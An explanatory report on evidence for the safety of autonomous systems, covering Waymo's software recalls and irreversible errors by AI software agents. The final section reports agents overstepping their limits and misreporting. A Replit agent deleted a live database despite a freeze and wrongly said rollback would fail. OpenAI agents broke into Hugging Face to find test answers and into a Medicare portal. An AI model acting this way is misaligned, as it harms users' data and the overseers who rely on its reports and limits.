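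Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who studied software reliability in London, put the limit in terms of prediction in the same year. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* hours without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50 percent. The chance is 99 percent only for the next 10 hours. Greater confidence requires knowledge beyond the operating record.

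### Ways to need fewer hours, and what they assume

Counting near misses or minor accidents provides evidence sooner because they are more common. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion of the RAND study, the reliability engineer Peter Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. He reckoned that a million miles would then be enough, since seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal (Bishop 2016, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*).

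The method assumes that the ratio of minor to serious accidents stays the same, which can be checked against Waymo's data. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one, while Waymo has had 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about 10 serious ones, but there were 3. The method would have overestimated serious crashes here, but it could also underestimate them, for example if robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, as Liu suspects.

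Nobody knows what fraction of household robots' unexpected contacts cause serious injury. If it were one in 300, a developer could meet the target by showing that the robot has fewer than 300 contacts per million hours, which would take only 10,000 hours of operation. But if the robot then began to carry knives and one contact in ten caused a serious injury, the true injury rate could be 30 times the claimed limit.

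**Prior evidence** can replace some of the hours. In a Bayesian analysis, the developer begins with a probability for each possible rate and revises it as data arrive. If an earlier robot worked *b* hours without a serious injury and a new one has worked *n*, and the developer counts the old hours at a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the upper bound is about

3 / (*wb* + *n*)

If the old robot's 4 million hours count at half weight, the new robot needs only 1 million of its own. If they count at one tenth, it needs 2.6 million. The result depends heavily on a judgement of how similar the two robots are. Insurers have long weighted past claims this way to price new risks, and they call the practice credibility. It suits them because a wrong price loses them money, whereas an overconfident robot developer may injure a customer's child.

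Narrower tasks make the relevant hours easier to collect. Suppose a robot can injure people only when it works near them, which is 1 percent of the time. The developer can concentrate its tests on that 1 percent. After 30,000 injury-free hours near people, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 10,000 such hours, or one per million hours of normal work. This takes a hundredth of the testing hours otherwise needed. It assumes that the robot still spends only 1 percent of its time near people after delivery, and that those people behave like the people in the tests. The share would rise if, for example, an owner started cooking beside the robot every evening.

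Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations and use the results to estimate how often crashes would happen in normal driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed 6 of 14 required driving skills and had an estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests endangered nobody and gave a strong reason to keep the system off public roads.

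Such an estimate assumes that the simulator is accurate and that testers know how common each dangerous situation is. The simulator's accuracy is doubtful for robots that handle objects. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined 2,060 simulated episodes and found errors in how contact was simulated in 80 of them, including 52 of the 190 failures. Errors in a few percent of episodes hardly change an average score, but they can badly distort a count of rare accidents.

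Arguments from design start from what the machine can do. Engineers can show from physics that a motor is too weak to crush a hand, which no number of injury-free hours could establish as firmly. They can also combine two safeguards. If the control model makes a dangerous movement once per 1,000 hours and a separate monitor misses one such movement in 1,000, a serious accident should happen about once per million hours. A few thousand hours are enough to test the model, and a few thousand trials are enough to test the monitor.

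This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because confirming it takes as much data as testing the whole system. If both parts fail for the same reason in 2 percent of the dangerous movements, such as glare that blinds the camera they share, the rate is at least 20 accidents per million hours. Giving the monitor its own sensor makes a shared failure less likely, but the developer still has to think of the glare in advance.

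Safety arguments based on a robot's design depend most on foreseeing what could go wrong, while a long operating record depends on this least because it also counts accidents that nobody imagined. A developer can use weak motors and a low, stable base so that millions of hours of evidence aren't needed to rule out crushing and toppling. That evidence is still needed for hazards that depend on the robot's judgement, such as leaving a hot pan within a child's reach.

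## Waymo's software recalls of 2025 and 2026: one error in every vehicle

In August 2025, Waymo released a version of its driving software that led some of its robotaxis to drive past stopped school buses. The cars hit nobody, so the error does not appear in the crash statistics. But the whole driverless fleet eventually ran that version, and any car in it could make the same mistake. Waymo dealt with the error through a *software recall*, a formal safety-defect filing with NHTSA whose remedy is a software change. No car had to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and updates their software over the air.

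### Why the cars drove on

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed down, then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software already included a feature that kept the cars from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it out of the bus's way.

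Both parts are sensible on their own. Engineers who tested them separately might well have found nothing wrong, because the error occurred only when the old feature and the new predictions were combined in the presence of a stopped school bus. Cruise's pullover was also meant to keep the road clear.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September. A driverless car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and away along the bus's left side. By late November, the school district in Austin had documented 19 such cases since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

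The August release probably doesn't explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, so at least one seems to predate the flawed version.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when many units fail for one shared reason. Suppose a city puts up a new kind of road sign, and each of 3,000 human drivers independently has a 1 percent chance of misreading it. About 30 will get it wrong, and it is very unlikely that more than 50 will. If 3,000 cars instead run the same software, and that software has a 1 percent chance of misreading the sign, the average is still 30, but there is a 99 percent chance that no car gets it wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 3,000 do.

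NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a single media report of a Waymo car going around a bus in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, and after talking to Waymo, the agency judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be "high". If a human driver had done the same thing, the police would have learned almost nothing about other drivers.

Fleets rarely fail all at once, because cars with the same software meet different situations. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026), said the fleet encounters school buses "thousands" of times a week. If the figure was 3,000, and if all 25 cases documented in Austin and Atlanta happened during the roughly nine weeks when the flawed version was in wide use, about one encounter in 1,000 went wrong. The real share was probably higher, since nobody documented every encounter.

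An event outside the software can also disable many cars at once. In December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stalled at the dark intersections. They blocked one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and at least 63 of them had to be retrieved manually, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that these requests had piled up.

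In a hypothetical example, 40 operators who each take 20 seconds to answer a request can handle 120 requests a minute, which is ample when a few cars need help. If 800 cars request help at once, the last one waits almost seven minutes. Stopping to request help is reasonable for each car, but together the stopped cars block the streets.

Robots in a hospital could fail in the same way if they all lost their network connection and stopped in the corridors. Robots from different manufacturers may also fail for the same reason if they run on the same foundation model. A hospital that bought two brands as a precaution would then have less protection than it thought.

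### The distance driven before the fix

The harm that a shared error can do grows with the distance the fleet covers before somebody corrects it. Eleven weeks passed between the release of 20 August and the first corrected version on 5 November. At the 2 million miles a week that NHTSA cited, the fleet drove

11 × 2 million = 22 million miles

in that time. This overstates the exposure, because most cars received the flawed version only in mid-September. The table starts there and uses the dates in Waymo's recall report.

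| Stage | Duration | Miles driven on the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wide release to the first known error (22 September) | About 7 days | 2 million |
| First known error to the decision to send a fix (30 October) | 38 days | 11 million |
| Decision to the first corrected cars (5 November) | 6 days | 1.7 million |
| Rollout to the rest of the fleet (17 November) | 12 days | 1.7 million, if the rollout was steady |

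The total is about 16 million miles. A person with a bad driving habit who covers 13,000 miles a year would need more than 1,200 years to reach that total.

Waymo's cars drove two thirds of the miles between the first known error and the decision to send a fix. Over-the-air updates shorten only the last stage, delivering the fix. Before that, Waymo had to notice that its cars were passing school buses more often than before, find out why, and write and validate a change. Waymo found the first known error through its own monitoring, not from a citation, and engineers linked it to the new release only later.

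Waymo sent out a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. It could in principle have rolled every car back to the version from before 20 August as soon as it suspected the new one. A rollback requires knowing only which release caused the problem. But it would also have removed any other improvements in the August release, and it would not have fixed any cases with an older cause.

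The same delay becomes more serious as a fleet grows. Waymo's 2025 recall over collisions with gates and chains covered 1,212 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). Its November 2026 recalls cover 4,488 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). If each car drives as far as before, an error that takes eight weeks to correct now affects almost four times as many miles of driving.

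### Releasing to a few cars first

Developers limit this exposure with a *staged release*. They install a new version on a small group of machines, watch for problems, and extend it step by step. The August release took almost four weeks to reach most of Waymo's cars, and the company also sent out the hotfix in stages.

A small group is more likely to reveal a common error than a rare one. The earlier formula for retries, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance of seeing at least one error in *n* encounters, where *p* is now the chance that an encounter goes wrong. The table is based on an assumed 3,000 school-bus encounters a week for the whole fleet.

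| Share of the fleet with the new version | Encounters per week | Chance of an error within a week, if 1 encounter in 20 goes wrong | Same, if 1 in 1,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 79% | 3% |
| 10% | 300 | Over 99.9% | 26% |
| 100% | 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

A small first group is therefore likely to miss rare errors, though it catches frequent ones well. With 1 percent of the fleet, Waymo would need almost two years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer error once. The first known case came about a week after the wide release, which roughly matches the last row, though the number of encounters is an assumption.

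Somebody also has to recognise the error when it happens. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything may produce a log that looks like an ordinary trip. Testers can make such errors easier to catch by sending the first group of cars to streets with schools at eight in the morning, but only for hazards they have thought of.

Shadow mode would suit this error well. While the old version keeps a car waiting behind the bus, the new one runs passively and may propose to drive on. That proposal is wrong whatever other road users did next, so an engineer doesn't need to guess the outcome. If every car ran the new version this way, the developer would have 3,000 encounters a week to check, with no risk to any child. Each car would need enough spare computing power to run two versions.

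Releasing a fix in stages leaves some cars running the flawed version for longer. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the school-bus behaviour, and the last dates from 14 November, when the rollout of the fix was still under way. Sending the fix to every car on 5 November would have avoided perhaps 1.7 million miles on the flawed version, but it would also have put a hurried change on the whole fleet at once. In October 2025, owners of Jeep's 4xe plug-in hybrids reported that an over-the-air update had cut their drive power, in some cases on the road. An update that disables a vehicle may also leave it unable to receive the next update.

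### Whether the school-bus fix worked

In December 2025, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars.

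Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

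The cars may have improved even though most of the incidents came after the fix. The flawed version was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If the later incidents were spread over that whole year, the weekly rate could have fallen by as much as four fifths. If they stopped by the end of March, as the citations did, they all happened within 19 weeks of the fix, and the weekly rate over that period fell by little more than half at most, which would be a poor result for a fix to an error that endangers children.

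Waymo's reply is stronger evidence about how its cars drive now than about whether the original fix worked. The 12 citations came within about seven weeks. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 20 in the first twelve weeks of the new school year in autumn 2026, but by its own count it received none. If that count is correct, chance is very unlikely to explain the drop. But later changes may have caused the improvement, and a citation depends on a police officer or a bus camera catching the car.

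One of the later incidents had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No change to the feature about priority vehicles could have prevented this, but a rule that keeps the car stopped while its own cameras show a stop arm might have.

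The filings also differ on the number of vehicles, with 3,067 in the recall and 2,895 in the query. RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026) presents the lower figure as the number of cars that Waymo had updated by 17 November 2025. That conflicts with the recall report, in which Waymo stated that all 3,067 received the update, and NHTSA was still using 3,067 in January 2026. Waymo may have retired 172 cars of this generation before the query, but that is a guess.

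### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo responded much faster to a flooded road in April 2026 because it did not wait for new software. On 20 April an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. When Waymo filed the recall on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

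A company can impose a restriction of this kind before it knows why the software failed. The restriction also meant that the cars no longer had to judge the water, which was the skill that had failed. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has also issued a software recall over smoke, another temporary hazard that ordinary maps don't show.

It was harder to keep cars out of freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, describes 13 incidents. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Either the cars had not recognised the zone, or their software had given more weight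 to avoiding other freeway hazards. The April measures had dealt with closures planned in advance, but evidently did not stop cars from steering between cones to avoid other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began sending out new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be in one.

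That did not end the problem either. Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then halted freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a new recall on 19 November, before the remedy was finished. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

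A restriction can also apply only at certain times of day. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. On 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The car that passed the bus on 12 January was driving at 7:55 in the morning, so Waymo was not following the restriction by then. If it had been, the wrong answer from Michigan would have had no consequences, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service each school day, including the busiest ones.

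Robot makers can use the same tool. If one household robot sets fire to a tea towel, the company can bar all its robots from cooking that same evening and still let them fold laundry. The company has to choose a limit that the robots can follow reliably. A robot needs only a map of the home to stay out of the kitchen, but to avoid touching anything hot it has to recognise hot things, which may be what it failed to do in the first place.

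### Correcting a fleet and correcting people

Human drivers make the same mistakes, and a software update can't correct them. Five other vehicles passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still. A fine may teach one of those drivers to stop, but it does nothing for the others in the city. When Waymo corrects an error, every car gets the correction and keeps it. This advantage of a fleet is one reason to judge a robotaxi company by how its error rates change over time as well as by its worst week.

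How fast the correction comes varies a great deal.

| Error | Vehicles recalled | First step | First known event to new software on the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | Software fix | 8 weeks |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on roads and weather, the same day | Unfinished when Waymo filed the recall |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving | 11 weeks |
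| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Halt to freeway driving | Unfinished in late November 2026 |
| Moving off against an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | Software update | 26 weeks |

A company can therefore impose restrictions on a fleet, or send it software that already exists, within hours. But in these cases, working out what to change took weeks or months, and some of the changes had to be revised.

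The last row concerns a collision on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Cross traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about six months later. The update makes a repeat less likely, but it cannot undo the collision.

When a company has many robots, the number of people injured before it corrects an error depends on how it reacts to the first injury. Suppose that 10,000 household robots each work eight hours a day, and that a new software release makes each robot burn somebody once per 100,000 hours of work, on average. The robots would then burn 0.8 people a day. If the company takes eight weeks to find and fix the error, as long as Waymo took to fix its cars' behavior around school buses, about 45 people are burned.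 If the company responds within a day of the first burn by barring all the robots from handling hot things, about two people are burned.

To respond faster, the company has to treat a single burn as probable evidence about all 10,000 robots, even though it could still be one customer's bad luck. It will sometimes restrict the whole fleet over an accident that would never have happened again. Some customers will then miss a cooked dinner, but the company can lift the restriction the next morning.

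## Software agent errors that could not be undone

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs the portal could repair it, but neither repairs nor backups could undo the agent's access to the files. By contrast, when a household robot breaks an ordinary glass, the owner can replace the glass for a few dollars. Errors like the agent's are the best evidence that physical errors are not always harder to undo.

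### Four incidents and what people recovered

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit coding agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent told him a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back. LatestLY reproduces his posts about the deletion and the recovery, both dated 18 July.

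Saved checkpoints made this error reversible, but the agent's wrong answer could have made it permanent, because a user who believed that answer might have started rebuilding the database by hand. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes a Replit spokesperson as saying that the agent had hallucinated the claim and now searches the company's documentation before answering.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes another loss that came to light a few days later. A user asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for a folder that had never existed. The files were gone, whereas a cup that a robot puts on the wrong shelf is still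 somewhere in the room.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached an internal database, five customer datasets, some source code and an object containing 136 keys, according to Dubach's summary in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company cut them off on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that by 16 July the company had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and found no tampering with public models.

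The Medicare agent was assigned to research medical spending. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

| Incident | Lost or exposed | Recovered | Time | Beyond recovery |
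|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | The data | Apparently within a day | Any changes newer than the checkpoint |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | One user's files | Nothing by the agent | – | The files, unless the user had copies |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal data, customer datasets, credentials | Control of the systems, with new credentials | About a week from the first action to the rebuilt machines | The secrecy of what the agents read |
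| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Statistics, file names, parts of program files | The chance to repair the portal | 83 days until the operator received a warning | The secrecy of what the agent read |

The two data losses could be undone only if a copy existed, but the two disclosures would have been irreversible no matter how many copies the owners had kept.

### What a disclosure takes away

A backup restores lost information, but it can't undo a disclosure, because the owner still has the information and the harm is that somebody else has it too. To undo the harm, the owner would have to remove every other copy and make every reader forget. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't let a company that uses their classes move a disclosure out of the irreversible class, whatever backups it keeps.

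Copies also spread beyond the first recipient. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face intrusion, including one to store data. *Always-On Agents* warns that even within a single agent, a record deleted at its source can survive in summaries and other data derived from it.

Some disclosed information can still become useless. Once Hugging Face had revoked a stolen key, the key no longer gave access to anything. A bank can likewise replace a card number, and a government can reissue a passport. Replacement is a form of compensation, and it often works well if it happens before anyone has used the secret. People can't easily replace a medical history or a home address.

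The lasting harm from a disclosure also depends on who received the file. If the only outside copies are in OpenAI's logs, OpenAI can remove most of the possible harm by deleting them, though Hugging Face would have to trust that the deletion was complete. Nobody could be sure of deleting every copy of a file that an agent had posted on a public website. Treating every disclosure as equally irreversible is a cautious rule for deciding what an agent may do alone, but it exaggerates the lasting damage from the milder cases.

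Investigators often can't tell how much data got out. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had extracted data from its database in bulk. Dubach points out that this finding covers only the logs the company reviewed, so it doesn't prove that no data got out.

### Noticing the error and having the authority to fix it

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. Agency staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

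OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed when questioned by a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have stayed hidden without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had held back because it wanted to understand the facts first, but should have given a warning sooner.

Hugging Face itself detected the intruders, but OpenAI had missed an earlier sign of what its agents were doing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found traces of OpenAI's agents testing the site from two users' accounts as early as 13 May. There was no evidence of a breach at that point. The researcher argued that OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion if it had caught this activity in May.

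The speed of software agents only partly explains such delays. The July campaign involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute, and a person can type commands at that rate. But the agents continued through a weekend, most of their actions failed, and none had a visible physical effect. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all. Hugging Face reconstructed the events within hours by having other AI agents analyse the log.

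Finding old errors is expensive as well. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

The party that caused an error may lack the authority to repair it, even after somebody notices. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI hadn't realised until then that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Only Hugging Face could cancel its credentials, just as only the Australian agency could repair its portal. In a home, by contrast, anyone can sweep up a broken glass.

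Repairing software can also require somebody to be physically present. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The failure did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike withdrew the update the same day, but many computers crashed before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair these by hand, which left customers with weeks of work.

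### How many agent actions are irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi applied their five classes of reversibility to 536 tools that agents can call, including tools for editing files, changing databases, controlling a browser and making payments. The tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. Of these tools, 333 only read information and 203 can change something.

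| Class | Tools | Share of the 203 | Labels that a reviewer confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, restorable | 31 | 15% | 1 of 31 |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 9% | 5 of 16 |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 19% | 11 of 33 |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 57% | 30 of 34 |

By this count, more than half of the tools that change anything can do something irreversible, and fewer than one in six allow the previous state to be restored exactly.

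The labels are draft judgments that Waghmare and Sufi wrote and checked with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148 tools, including some that only read data. This was not an independent check, because he had helped write the labels and mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools. Sufi moved another 67 to a less reversible class and only six to a more reversible one. He reclassified 30 of the 31 tools that had been labeled restorable in the draft.

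The count is also a poor measure of how often agents take irreversible actions. Each label describes the broadest effect a tool can have, so a database tool that can destroy records counts as irreversible even if an agent mostly uses it to correct spelling. Sending a routine message to a customer also counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary tasks, in areas such as retail, air travel and telephone support. The rules would have required a person's approval for about 22 percent of the agents' calls. Most calls were therefore harmless or easy to undo, although most tasks included at least one that was neither.

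### When restoring the past erases later work

Restoring an earlier state can be a bad idea even when it is possible. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, simulated a colleague's later edit to the same file, and tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. They got the same results with four versions of the text that differed only in characters and line endings.

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
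|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped, keeping both edits | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Stopped, keeping both edits | Stopped, keeping both edits |

Restoring the snapshot recovered the original file perfectly but destroyed the colleague's work whenever there was any. A test that only compared the restored file with the original would have shown complete success.

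Undoing an agent's change in a database or version control system could also erase someone else's later work. In one experiment, an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but erased the new row. In another, a command meant to undo the agent's latest saved change removed a colleague's newer one instead. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims, so they don't measure how often such losses happen in practice.

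Commercial rollbacks can have the same effect. According to Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Lemkin lost little this way because he acted quickly.

The cost of waiting is easy to estimate. Suppose an agent wrongly alters one record in a shop's database of 10,000 records, while staff and customers make 200 correct changes an hour, each to a random record. Restoring the whole database after *t* hours erases 200*t* correct changes. Repairing only the altered record avoids this, provided that nobody has changed it since. The chance of that is

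(1 − 1/10,000)^(200*t*) ≈ *e*^(−*t*/50)

| Time until somebody notices | Correct changes erased by a full restore | Chance that the record is still untouched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 98% |
| 6 hours | 1,200 | 89% |
| 1 day | 4,800 | 62% |
| 1 week | 33,600 | 3% |

If the error costs the shop $10,000 and each erased change costs $5, a full restore is worthwhile only within the first 10 hours. Errors in a shared database therefore have a deadline for correction, as a moving robot's errors do, but the deadline is hours away rather than a second or two.

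Good record-keeping extends the deadline for undoing an error. Vanlightly recommends logging every operation before it takes effect, as many databases do. The shop can then restore the old snapshot and repeat the correct changes from the log. This works unless later changes depended on the error. If the agent set a price of $4 instead of $40, customers may have ordered the product and the warehouse may have shipped it, and correcting the database would not bring the parcels back.

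*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar build-up within a single agent's work. An agent that makes an unchecked assumption at its second step bases later steps on it, usually without recording that it was guessing. By the time somebody notices, there may be a dozen actions to reverse and no record of where the mistake began.

### Reach, speed and visibility

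A robot arm can harm only the people and things within its reach, while a software error can affect everyone whose data or service depends on the system. A single faulty software release at a company of Amazon's size can affect millions of customers (Fortune, 2026). Disclosures of personal data can affect as many people. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, none of which it attributes to AI agents. One at the prescription service MediSecure exposed personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

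Small harms add up at that scale. If each of those people had spent one hour checking accounts and replacing documents, the total would have been 12.9 million hours, or about 180 working lives of 72,000 hours each. A kitchen robot would have to do a great deal of damage to cause that much harm. An agent can expose a million records in one action. Robots with the same software can also repeat an error widely, as Waymo's cars did with school buses, but each robot has to encounter the hazard first.

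Physical errors are usually easier to notice than software errors. Broken glass makes a noise, and an injured person calls for help, so somebody can stop the robot before it repeats the movement. The Medicare breach produced no such signal for 83 days. But a robot that leaves a gas tap slightly open or puts tablets in the wrong box may also do harm that nobody notices for hours.

These cases do not show that the typical software error is worse than the typical injury. A crushed hand affects only one person, but it is a grave and permanent injury, whereas the Medicare disclosure, though also permanent, had little consequence.

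### Backups, previews and delays

Developers can often make a software agent's errors reversible before they happen, which is a large advantage over the physical world. After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent experimenting on a test database could not damage a live one. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. IT Brew describes a product from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots of files, databases and settings so that a customer can reverse an agent's changes. Rubrik's head of AI cautioned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

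A backup has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent may delete it along with the original. Restoring the files should not depend on the agent either. Vanlightly argues that an agent which has lost track of the real state of the files is a poor choice to restore them, because the same false belief would guide the repair. If the data is confidential, each backup is also another copy that somebody could disclose and that the owner has to find when a customer asks for deletion.

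Many cloud services have a "dry run" option that previews what a command would do without carrying it out. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face used this option for every destructive command they sent to the cloud service. The preview comes from the system that would carry out the command, so it can be more accurate than a simulation of a robot's grip. It does not protect against disclosure, because an agent that previews a secret has read it.

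*Delays* hold an action back so that somebody can cancel it. An email program that lets users "unsend" a message usually just waits before sending it. If errors come to light after *m* hours on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, a delay of *d* hours catches a share of them equal to

1 − *e*^(−*d*/*m*)

If errors take half an hour to notice on average, a one-hour delay is long enough to catch 86 percent of them, but if they take 83 days, it is long enough to catch only 0.05 percent. Delays therefore help only where a person or a monitoring program examines the waiting actions. One of IT Brew's interviewees set up a second agent that holds new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can reject them before they overwrite good ones.

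Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose software around the agent that automatically blocks an action if required information is missing, the agent has not confirmed the state it relies on, or nobody has approved a binding step. A check that the new folder existed would have saved the files that Gemini CLI destroyed. In a preliminary evaluation with 144 scenarios and seven model families, their method blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions. It remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the scenarios in which the agent had proper authorisation. About one hazardous action in ten still got through, which is too many when an agent handles payments.

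Pausing for approval slows agents down. In the recordings that Waghmare and Sufi analysed, agents completed 770 ordinary tasks successfully. Under the proposed rules, only 119 of those tasks would have run without a request for approval. Companies that want fast agents will be tempted to switch the requests off, and people who receive many requests may approve them without reading them.

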